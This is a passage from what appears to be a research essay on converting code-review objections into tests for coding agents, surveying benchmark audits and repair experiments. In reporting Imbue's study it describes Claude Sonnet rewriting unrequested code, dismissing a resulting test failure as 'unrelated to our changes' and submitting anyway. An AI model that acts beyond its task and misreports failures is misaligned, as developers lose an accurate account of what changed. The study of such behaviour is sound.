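| PR-Agent | 524 | 16 | 38 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 16 | 31 | 20.1% |

Together, the four tools led to fixes that passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. The human reviewers' score is 100% only because Zhang and colleagues had already dropped every comment that didn't lead their coding agent to a passing fix.

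The tools are almost level on behavioural tests, and Claude Code's whole lead over Codex comes from structural tests. Claude Code made four times as many comments as Codex, which gave it more chances to suggest the specific fix a structural test requires. The number of comments can't be the full explanation, because Devin Review made just as many as Claude Code and did less well. Still, a ranking that depends so heavily on structural tests may partly measure how often a tool proposes the same fix as a human, as well as how often it finds the same fault.

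A tool that misses the human's objection may still make useful comments. Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 77 useful because each identified a valid problem or suggested an improvement. The sample is small, and the judges were researchers, who may be more patient than a busy project team.

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. They used only known bugs and left out style and structure as too subjective. In a single pass, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 27% of the bugs, and another model rated 84% of its comments useful. When the researchers made GPT-5.2 look again for bugs it had missed, it found 33%, but the share of useful comments fell to 66%.

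Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced. The benchmark that Hollon published in July 2026 contains 64 problems that trusted reviewers had found in LangSmith's code. The strongest models found about 30% of them, which is close to the best c-CRAB score, although a language model, not tests, judged the results. A model called Luna had done poorly, but when its prompt told it to trace what depended on the changed code and check its findings against related code, it beat Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on a subset of 20 tasks. Those two models had the ordinary prompt.

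Researchers disagree about what AI reviewers tend to overlook. In c-CRAB, AI tools commented on robustness and testing more often than human reviewers did, and on design, documentation and maintainability much less often. A test contract built from the tools' comments would therefore over-represent objections that are easy to test, even before the test writer discarded any. At Meta, however, design accounted for 16.2% of AI comments and 3.6% of human ones, while security accounted for 2.0% of AI comments and 19.1% of human ones.

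Part of this disagreement comes from Meta's sampling. Maddila and colleagues compared human comments that had led to changes with all AI comments, whether or not they had led to changes. Among AI comments that engineers accepted and acted on, design fell to 3.3% and security rose to 20.1%, almost the same as for people. Engineers at Meta evidently don't act on many of the AI reviewer's design comments, so a team that turned every AI comment into a test would enforce many objections that its engineers would have ignored.

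AI reviewers score lowest on files where almost nothing can run. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. These files contain ordinary prose, and no test can determine whether a rule in them is needed. The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about such files, then gave three AI reviewers the same pull requests and the full projects. Codex with GPT-5.5 found 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 3.2%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro found 3.9%. Together they found 6.9%.

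Yang and colleagues contrast this with the 20–32% in c-CRAB and conclude that agents are much better at reviewing code than at reviewing instructions. They may be right, but some of the gap comes from how the concerns were selected, because c-CRAB had removed those that were hard to verify and their own collection kept them. Within their collection, the agents did a little better where they could check a claim against the project or general knowledge, such as whether a command works or a fact is out of date. They did worst at judging whether a rule belonged in the file at all. For example, a maintainer of Quarkus, a Java framework, had asked about one rule, "are we certain we want AIs to be using onlyIf?"

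Authors later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that the agents caught.

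## How often does the test say what the reviewer meant?

Even an objection that is suitable for testing can be turned into a bad test. A test that is too strict rejects code that resolves the objection, which blocks good work or pushes the agent towards one particular repair. A test that is too weak accepts code that doesn't resolve the objection, and this is harder to notice because the test passes.

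### One objection, three tests

Suppose an agent writes this function for an online shop:

```python
def final_price(price, discount):
    return price - price * discount / 100
```

A reviewer objects: "A discount over 100% gives a negative price." Here are three tests that someone might write from that sentence, with a small helper that turns an error into the word "error":

```python
def price_or_error(discount):
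    try:
        return final_price(50, discount)
    except ValueError:
        return "error"

def test_too_strict():
    assert final_price(50, 120) == 0

def test_too_weak():
    result = price_or_error(120)
    assert result == "error" or result >= 0

def test_sound():
    assert price_or_error(120) in (0, "error")
    assert price_or_error(300) in (0, "error")
    assert price_or_error(20) == 40
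```

On the original code, a 120% discount gives a price of -10, so all three tests fail for the reason the reviewer gave and satisfy the fail-before check. They differ in which repairs they accept. The agent could sensibly stop the price at 0 or refuse the discount with an error, and the reviewer didn't say which. `test_too_strict` accepts only the price of 0. `test_too_weak` accepts both repairs, but it also accepts a function that drops the minus sign, so that a customer pays nothing with a 100% discount and 10 with a 120% discount. `test_sound` accepts both sensible repairs and rejects the function that drops the minus sign, and its last line checks that ordinary discounts still work.

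Even `test_sound` involves a guess, since it would reject an agent's code for raising an unrelated type of error. The PostHog test that searches for the word TextField has both faults.

### What the 84% in c-CRAB measures

Zhang and colleagues checked their own tests for these faults. Two of them independently compared the test with the reviewer's comment and the relevant lines of code in 50 randomly chosen instances, and judged whether the test faithfully captured the concern. They report an "agreement rate of 84%" and conclude that the tests generally match the reviewers' concerns. They attribute the remaining cases to tests that covered only part of a comment or, occasionally, fitted one implementation too closely.

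As worded, the 84% is how often the two judges agreed with each other, including any tests they agreed were bad, so it isn't the share of tests that are faithful. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many tests both judges approved, so on this reading that share could be anything up to 84%. Some agreement is also due to chance. If each judge had approved 90% of the tests at random, they would have agreed about 82% of the time.

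The audit is therefore weak evidence, though it shows that both faults occur. It also covered tests that the real fix had already passed and that an agent had passed without seeing them. Tests written during live review get neither check, so they are probably less faithful than the audited ones.

### Tests written for one particular fix

Much larger audits exist for a related kind of test. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives a coding agent a problem description from a Python project and grades the agent's patch with hidden tests from the pull request that originally solved the problem. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to screen 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

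The screening missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in another 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

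A test can enforce one particular implementation, as in a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. According to the description, the diagrams that pylint draws should include type hints. The developer who solved the problem wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails before any check runs. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one of the three bugs fixed in the original pull request, but the tests cover all three.

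OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision that 200 were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It attributes this to developers writing the tests in a pull request "to validate a specific change", not to define what any correct solution must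 do.

Two AI models judging from the text alone reach similar figures. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the task description and the tests. They asked whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write if they had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. A task counted as too strict if both models answered no. On clear cases from OpenAI's 2024 screening, the pair caught 65 of 67 bad tasks and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 good ones. They flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro.

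In one flagged task, from Django, a form crashed when somebody submitted an enormous year, and the person who reported it asked only for the crash to stop. The test passes only if the form returns the exact text "0-0-0". The form already returned whatever the user had typed for other invalid dates, so a developer who made it do the same here would stop the crash but fail the test.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the suspect tests and then reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, of which 61% now passed. Loosening any test lets more code through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosening had turned a reasonable test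 into a weak one. The 61% must also include some wrong patches, so Aggarwal and Hu treat it as an upper limit.

Strict tests are unfair to the agent in these benchmarks because the tests are hidden. An agent that could read its test contract would write a function called `get_annotation` and pass, but the strict test would then harm the project by adding a design choice that no reviewer had asked for.

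### Tests that wrong code can pass

Audits that start from failures are bad at finding weak tests, because a weak test lets incorrect code pass. Researchers have had to look for weak tests by running accepted patches on new inputs.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench problems, ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' patches, and checked by hand any case where the two behaved differently. It found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified problems. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests for those problems, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. One problem required seaborn, a charting library, to handle missing values in two columns, x and y. The original test had missing values in both columns. One agent's patch removed them from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths, so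 it passed the test but failed whenever only one column had a missing value.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied patches from three coding tools that had passed SWE-bench's tests. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the original pull request had changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. A team using test contracts can easily avoid this mistake by running the project's whole suite along with the new tests.

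They also had a model write tests to distinguish an agent's patch from the human fix, and found different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are incorrect. For the rest of the 77, they could not be certain the difference was an error, so a test that required a patch to behave exactly like the human fix would often be too strict.

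Strengthening weak tests can cause the same problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first adds tests for code that the old Verified tests never ran, then creates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests that reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 problems and found that in 53 of them the new tests had become tied to the developers' own fix. After the team revised or removed those tests, the stronger suite still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

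SWE-Bench Pro also has weak tests. OpenAI's engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of its tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, in which lenient tests were the most common problem. One task is to change NodeBB, a program for running discussion forums, so that people can register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so neither checks whether people can register without one.

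The usual remedy for bad tasks in a benchmark is to remove them. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed 113 tasks from Pro because somebody had published evidence of a specific defect in each, which left 618. For 109 of the removed tasks, the evidence concerned the task's specification, and for three, the developers' own fix failed the tests. This remedy doesn't work in review, because the reviewer's objection remains after a team discards a bad test for it.

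### Writing tests from a specification alone

The tests in SWE-bench came from people who had a fix. In live review, the test writer has only the reviewer's words and the faulty code. In *TestSuiteBench*, a closer comparison, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write complete test suites for 165 command-line programs from written specifications, with no access to the code. Half of the specifications are longer than 5,600 words.

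They measured the suites in two ways. The validity rate is the share of an agent's tests that pass on the real program, so it falls when tests are too strict or wrong. The mutation score is the share of mutants that an agent's valid tests catch, so it falls when tests are too weak. A mutant is a version of the program that a model changed to break one requirement in the specification while disturbing as little else as possible. Each program had 74 mutants on average, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one test in the reference suite.

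| Agent's model | Tests valid (%) | Mutants caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1 | 55.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1 | 19.3 |

Given a thorough specification, the best agents seldom write a test that the correct program fails, but they miss almost half of the planted faults. Even combined, the tests from Opus, Sol and Gemini miss 41%. When Egashira and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol run the real program while writing its tests, more of the tests were valid, but the share of mutants it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so uncertainty about the right answers can't be why it missed so many.

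The agents mostly failed to try enough inputs. The specification for ast-grep, a code search tool, allows a search to cover several files, and one mutant ignores every file after the first. Opus caught the mutant with a two-file test, but Sol tested the search with only one file and missed it. The keyboard test in c-CRAB has the same gap because it tries only one input.

Testing a whole program is much harder than testing one objection, so we shouldn't expect half of all faulty repairs to pass a test contract. Validity may also look better here than it would in a gate. If 4% of tests are invalid and the errors are independent, about a third of ten-test contracts contain at least one test that correct code can't pass.

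For 30 programs, Egashira and colleagues replaced their own specifications with the developers' documentation, which was extensive by ordinary standards but less detailed than the specifications. Sol's mutation score dropped from 25.5% to 4.0%, and the share of valid tests dropped from 86.7% to 75.4%. A one-line objection is even less detailed than the documentation, although its scope is much narrower.

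### A filter that asks for written support

One way to keep strict tests out is to require a written reason for every assertion. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *BACKENDFORGE* while building a benchmark of 56 backend services, programs that store data and answer requests from other programs over the web. Each task has a prose specification and a formal list of the requests the service must accept and the responses it should give. The agent sees both documents, and Guo and colleagues wanted no test to require anything beyond them.

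Their example is a request to delete something that doesn't exist. Some services return code 404, meaning "not found". Others count the request as a success, since the item is gone either way, and return 204, which means the request succeeded and there is nothing to send back. Both are reasonable. If neither document specifies which code to return, a test that accepts only one adds a hidden requirement.

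Three AI agents share the work of adding tests. A test agent reads the two documents and proposes a test, which the system runs on a reference version of the service. If the reference passes, the system discards the test, because it has revealed nothing new. If the reference fails, either the reference has a bug or the test requires too much, and a review agent decides which.

The review agent may use only the two documents. It must ignore how the reference behaves, what similar products do, what is customary in the framework, and its own engineering preferences. It keeps a test only if the documents directly state the asserted requirement or necessarily imply it. It rejects tests that depend on an ambiguous response code, an unspecified order of results, or any rule stronger than the written one. It must not reject a test merely for being demanding. With each verdict, it must give a short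 reason and point to the supporting text or to the place where support is missing.

A code agent then repairs the reference until it passes the new test and all earlier ones. The agent is not allowed to edit the documents or the tests, but it can report that a test falls in a gap in the specification. The new test enters the benchmark only after the repaired reference passes all the tests.

The review agent rejected 113 candidates, most often because of overinterpretation of the task, unsupported assertions or gaps in the documents. The system admitted 640. Adding these to 7,250 existing tests cut the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed from 55.4% to 28.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7's share from 58.9% to 17.9%. Many of the new tests concern permissions and stored data, so a filter that rejects overly strict tests can evidently still admit difficult ones. But Guo and colleagues give no error rate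 for the review agent, and part of the drop could come from unsupported tests that it failed to reject.

### When the specification is one sentence

In the shop example, if the reviewer's sentence is the only document, this filter rejects `test_too_strict` because the reviewer didn't say that the price should be 0. It keeps `test_too_weak` because the reviewer did object to negative prices. It would probably also reject `test_sound`, which forbids a price of 10 for a 120% discount. A bigger discount obviously shouldn't raise the price, but the reviewer didn't write that down, and the review agent isn't allowed to rely on knowledge of the product. With so little text, a filter meant to remove overly strict tests also removes the assertions that keep a test from being too weak.

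The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as the implementing agent's instructions, the project's documentation or existing code. Aggarwal and Hu's judges count a detail as settled if convention or existing code settles it, though they can't see the project. In the Django case, a test writer who looked at how the form treats other invalid dates would at least have accepted a fix that returned what the user typed. But existing code may be wrong in the same way as the new code, and a test writer can't tell from it which of two reasonable repairs this reviewer had in mind.

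The reviewer can check whether the test matches what they meant. Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, built a prototype that gives a person this role at an earlier stage, when a team decides what its software should do. Several language models draft acceptance criteria, the conditions that the software must meet, and the tool shows the drafts side by side. The person selects, edits or regenerates them, and nothing is final until the person submits it. The tool also records each decision. The prototype shows that such a step is feasible but not that it helps, because Abbasi and colleagues claim no gain in accuracy and did not measure how much work the checking takes.

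Approving the tests takes reviewers' time, and teams turn to these tests partly because reviewers have little of it. The tests in c-CRAB average 32 lines, and a reviewer who wrote one sentence may not want to read that much code. Reading the tests would also reveal some faults more readily than others. A reviewer can see an assertion that the price must be exactly 0, but has to think of a missing input unaided.

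It would probably be better to ask the reviewer about the open choices in terms of behaviour, as Becker and colleagues did at Meta when they asked engineers whether a change was intended. A reviewer can answer "Should a 120% discount give a price of 0, an error, or either?" in a few seconds, and the answer determines how strict the test should be. To find where a test is too weak, a model could write several different repairs and look for an input on which they give different results, much as Wang and colleagues compared agents' patches with human ones. The reviewer would then see that one repair charges 10 for a 120% discount, and could rule it out without reading any code. Nobody appears to have tried this with review objections.

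If an objection can be read only one way, the test can go ahead without approval. When someone does ask the reviewer, the question should include what the current code does. The PostHog reviewer would presumably have approved a test that searched for TextField, but might have withdrawn the objection after learning that the existing field already had room for the three names.

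## Does giving the agent such tests produce better code?

Coding agents already write and run their own tests, and they can read a reviewer's objection as ordinary text. Turning the objection into a test is worth the effort only if it produces better code than these easier options. Nobody appears to have measured this with real review objections. The closest experiments use bug reports, AI reviewers and programming contests, and they suggest that the accuracy of the feedback matters more than its form.

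### The same mistake twice

*ExecCritic* gives the main reason for not relying on an agent's own tests, which is that they can miss the same cases as its code. Suppose a function fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case will repair the function for ordinary lists, then test it with an ordinary list. The test passes and the agent stops, although the bug is still there. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it is still overlooking the empty list when it chooses their inputs.

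Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found signs of this in real repairs. They looked at SWE-bench problems that Claude Code and Codex had failed to solve even though the agent had tested its own repair. The tests the agent chose to run had passed at least once in 81% of these failures for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a pass could have come from an unrelated test already in the project, and some of SWE-bench's own tests reject correct code. Still, an agent's report that its tests pass is weak evidence that it has fixed the bug.

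Lin and colleagues also told the agents not to run the project's tests at all. The share of problems that Claude Code and Codex solved then fell by an average of 1.25 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, first with a standard prompt and then with one that either asked them to write new tests or told them not to.

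| Model | New instruction | Solved with standard prompt | Solved with new prompt | Change in tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in problems solved is statistically significant, although the uncertainty for Kimi is wide enough to include a loss of 6.4 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved the same number of problems with each prompt, but it solved 27 only when told to write tests and another 27 only with the standard prompt. Each model tried each problem once per prompt, so chance could explain much of this variation.

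Many of the test files checked little. On the problems it solved with the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and only 5 assertions. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong.

Neither study is evidence against test contracts, because in both the agents wrote tests for their own work. Those tests made little difference, as would be expected if they repeated the agents' misunderstandings. The agents may also have needed little help. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code and Codex made only one edit in more than half of their attempts.

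### Tests from a separate agent

*ExecCritic* splits the work between two agents. The test writer receives the bug report and the faulty code, and never sees an attempted repair. It produces a test, the exact command that runs it, and a written statement of the expected behaviour. The statement has to name the input that triggers the bug and the minimum that correct code must do. It also has to cite evidence from the report or the project, describe the readings of the report that the test writer rejected, and list details that the test deliberately leaves open. These last requirements should discourage overly strict tests.

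A controlling program accepts the bundle only if the test runs properly on the faulty code and fails. The test writer has five tries. Once the bundle is accepted, the controlling program freezes it, so the implementing agent can change the code but not the test.

The implementing agent writes its first patch from the bug report alone. The controlling program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project, runs the frozen test, and gives the agent the output, but not the test's code or the written statement. If the test fails, the agent can revise its patch, up to five times.

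In one case from Django, a function was supposed to insist that an optional argument called `real_apps` be a set, one of Python's types of collection. In simplified form, the agent's first patch and its revision were:

```python
# First patch
if real_apps:
    assert isinstance(real_apps, set)

# Revised patch
if real_apps is not None:
    assert isinstance(real_apps, set)
```

Python treats an empty list as false, so the first patch skips the check and lets the list through. The test writer had written a test that requires an error for an empty list. After the test failed, the coding agent changed the condition, and the revised patch passed. This is the situation in the argument about shared mistakes, except that here a separate agent had thought of the empty list.

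A separate test writer may still miss what the implementing agent missed. *ExecCritic* mostly uses the same small open model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, in both roles, and two copies of a model can misread a bug report in the same way. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified. A test counts as correct if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix.

| Source of the test | Correct tests (%) | Solved by untrained implementing agent (%) | Solved by trained implementing agent (%) |
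|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

The middle column is the most informative, because only the source of the test changes. Tests from the untrained Qwen model lowered the implementing agent's score by 3.9 percentage points, or about 20 of the 500 problems, while tests from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, raised it by 4.1. Bad tests evidently led the agent to spoil correct repairs, even though it had been told that the test might be wrong and that it could submit a patch that failed it. Training didn't fix this either, since the same bad tests lowered the trained agent's score by 3.7 points.

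The best result for Qwen alone, 72.6%, came after the researchers trained a separate copy for each role. They rewarded the test writer for tests that failed on the faulty code, passed on the developers' fix, and distinguished correct repairs from incorrect ones. They rewarded the implementing agent for solving problems, with a bonus for solving them on the first attempt. The result was 11.4 points above the original 61.2%. Better first attempts, made before any test had run, accounted for 7.1 of those points, and feedback from the tests added the other 4.3.

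Even the 4.3 points may overstate the benefit of the tests. Writing a test and revising a patch both use extra computing, and the experiment didn't give the agent without tests an equal amount for further attempts. Extra computing can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also revised its patches with the untrained model's tests, and those tests made it worse. GPT-5.6 Sol solves far more problems than Qwen does, so its tests can also pass on knowledge that Qwen lacks. A good reviewer's objection does the same, so the result with GPT-5.6 Sol's tests may be a fair guide to what a knowledgeable reviewer's tests could achieve.

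Stronger implementing agents can benefit too, but the gain depends on the benchmark. With generated tests, GPT-5.6 went from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It reached 73.4% on Pro with feedback from the benchmark's own tests, though part of that gain is artificial because the same tests graded its work. *ExecCritic* suggests that a bundle of tests aimed at one behaviour leaves too much of a Pro problem unchecked. A typical Pro problem has three tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, compared with one in Verified. A test contract built from several objections might cover more, but it would still miss anything that no reviewer mentioned.

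*REAgent* (2026) reports that imperfect tests can substantially improve results, even though only 23% to 46% of its generated tests were correct on average. In *ExecCritic*, however, tests that were correct 22% of the time did harm. No single level of accuracy seems to separate helpful tests from harmful ones, and a lot probably depends on how a system responds when a test fails. A test writer's accuracy in one programming language also doesn't guarantee similar accuracy in another. *ExecCritic* trained its test writer only on Python, and it produced correct tests for 66.7% of Rust problems but 2.4% of Java problems.

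All these tests came from bug reports, not review comments. The *ExecCritic* test writer doesn't see the agent's patch, so its test may check something that the first attempt already gets right. A reviewer objects to a fault in the patch, so a faithful test of the objection would always give the agent something to fix. But a review comment usually gives the test writer less information than a bug report does, and nobody has measured which difference matters more.

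### Objections left as prose

*How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment in which agents received objections in ordinary language. Imbue had one agent attempt Python problems from SWE-Bench Pro. An AI reviewer commented on each patch, and a fixing agent revised it in response. The three agents shared no conversation, and the fixing agent couldn't see the tests Imbue used for scoring.

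The average score didn't change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all. Some reviews that left the score unchanged still improved the code. In one, the reviewer noticed that a program repeated its set-up work every time another part of the code requested its version number, because it never recorded that the set-up was finished. The fixing agent added the missing line. The program's answers stayed the same, so the scoring tests showed no improvement. Any experiment that scores code with tests, including those with results that favour giving agents tests, will undercount such repairs.

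Other reviews measurably improved the code. An agent's patch adding a feature to Ansible, a tool for managing computers, passed 22 of 23 tests. After the review, the code passed all 23, regardless of which model fixed it or how long the comments were.

A few reviews made the code worse. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus had correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model acting as the fixing agent, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which nobody had questioned. An existing test then failed. Sonnet decided the failure was "unrelated to our changes" and submitted the patch anyway. Imbue calls such changes overreach. Requiring the project's existing tests to pass would have blocked this patch.

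Imbue tested how often review damages good code, using 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer criticised 8 of them, usually for missing tests, and one patch broke after the fixing agent responded. One failure is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that asking an agent to address a harmless comment risks breaking working code.

Longer comments made overreach worse for Sonnet, the weaker model. Imbue compared full comments of more than 6,000 characters, which included the reviewer's reasoning, with summaries of under 1,000. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after reading full comments and 19 after reading summaries. Opus changed an average of 11 lines after full comments and 9 after summaries.

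One Ansible problem shows how large the difference could be. The reviewer had pointed out a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Sonnet fixed all three in 4 lines when it was given the summary, and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. When it was given the full comments, it rewrote 113 lines across 8 files, and the code passed only 8 of the 17 tests.

The averages come from 64 trials, presumably about 16 for each combination of model and comment length. Sonnet's largest revision was 343 lines, which would be nearly half of all the lines it changed in response to full comments. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size could depend on a few bad runs.

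Human developers also seem to prefer short, concrete comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to comments written by AI agents, found that the comments developers didn't accept were about 30% longer on average than the useful ones. Developers resolved 75.5% of comments that included suggested code and 64.5% of those that didn't. These are correlations, and long comments may concern harder problems.

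Imbue reduced Sonnet's overreach by changing the fixing agent's instructions. At first, Imbue told the agent to fix the issues identified. When Imbue instead told it to address an issue only if it was confident of the fix, Sonnet made smaller changes and its worst failures disappeared. The exact wording mattered little, as long as the agent had permission to skip issues it was unsure about. Opus behaved much the same either way. The agent may skip some valid objections, so Imbue recommends that people review whatever it leaves out.

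The implementing agent in *ExecCritic* had a similar option, but bad tests still did damage. Perhaps a model is more likely to act on a failed test than on a doubtful comment. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

### Tests and prose side by side

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing the two formats. They trained a model called Arbiter to judge programs written for programming contests. When it judges a program to be wrong, Arbiter writes a diagnosis in prose and a short script that generates an input meant to make the program fail. Two other models used this feedback to revise their programs up to eight times. They always received Arbiter's verdict, along with the prose, the input script or both. The table shows the average of their best scores, out of 100.

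| Revising model and difficulty | Verdict and input | Verdict and prose | Verdict, prose and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, easy | 92.5 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, medium | 65.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, hard | 13.4 | 20.1 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, easy | 96.8 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 84.1 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard | 35.8 | 39.1 | 38.3 |

Prose did better than the input in five of the six rows. In five rows, adding the input to the prose slightly lowered the score. This is the best evidence against converting objections into tests, but the comparison puts tests at a disadvantage. Arbiter's script produces only an input, without the expected result that a test would contain, and some of the inputs didn't make the program fail. The prose was also unusually good. Three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses and judged 83% correct.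 More than half of the correct diagnoses that identified a bug also described the behaviour needed to fix it.

*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which models had one attempt at repairing each of 394 short Python programs. GPT-4o repaired 60.4% of the programs when given test output and 50.2% when given comments that a small model had written in the role of a human reviewer. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 66.6% and 56.0%. Both models did better with a bare request to fix the code, which gave no information about the fault, than with the comments. In a smaller trial in Java, test output had no significant advantage over the bare request. All the models are now old, and repairing a single function is much easier than revising a pull request.

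The two studies' results differ on format, but they are consistent if accuracy matters more than format. Arbiter's diagnoses were mostly right and helped. The small model's comments appear to have misled the agents, much as the untrained Qwen model's tests did in *ExecCritic*. A team choosing between an accurate comment and a test that may be wrong should therefore send the comment.

The agent can rerun an accurate test after every edit and stop when it passes. An accurate written comment gives it no such stopping point, which may be one reason Sonnet went on to change code that nobody had criticised. Test output can also show where to look. In an *ExecCritic* case from Sphinx, a documentation tool, the agent first edited the wrong parser (the part of a program that interprets text). The test's output showed the garbled line `str) name (dict(str,)` instead of `name (dict(str, str))`, and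 the agent found the parser responsible within two revisions.

The finished Sphinx patch passed the test but still contained the useless edit to the first parser. A test checks that the code does what it must, but doesn't limit what else the agent changes. The project's other tests catch some of the damage from extra changes, but they can't detect unnecessary code that does no harm when it runs. A reviewer can set that limit in a few words by asking the agent to leave everything else alone.

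A reviewer's written comment can also give a reason that applies beyond the test's example. In the keyboard case, an agent that reads the comment about "rows" has reason to check every row, although the test covers only the first.

Sending the agent both the test and a written explanation therefore seems sensible. *ExecCritic* provides some support for this, because its implementing agent always had the bug report and good tests still improved the results. The gain may be small, though, since adding an input to a good diagnosis did not consistently help the agents in Deng and colleagues' study.

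Zhang and colleagues dropped some review comments because Claude Code couldn't pass the matching tests without seeing those tests. These comments would suit a proper experiment. Someone could give the same agent the comment, the test or both, then judge the revised code with fresh tests and human reviewers. The fresh tests would be essential because an agent that can see a test will pass it more often, whether or not its code is better.

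## Do such tests help a reviewer decide whether to accept the code?

People who favour test contracts expect them to help most when the reviewer is a weaker programmer than the agent that wrote the code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* examines this idea with six AI reviewers, all older or smaller models than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main agent they judged. Its tests came from bug reports and similar requests, not from review objections, and no human reviewers took part. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that matches the question more closely.

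### A patch that looks right

In Django, a query can select records by whether a field is empty, for example with `author__isnull=True`. A ticket opened by Ericson, in *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, pointed out that other values, such as 1, worked in simple queries but silently failed in some that combined several tables. The ticket asked Django to raise an error for anything except True or False. GPT-5.4 added this check, with the message shortened here:

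```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError("Must be True or False.")
```

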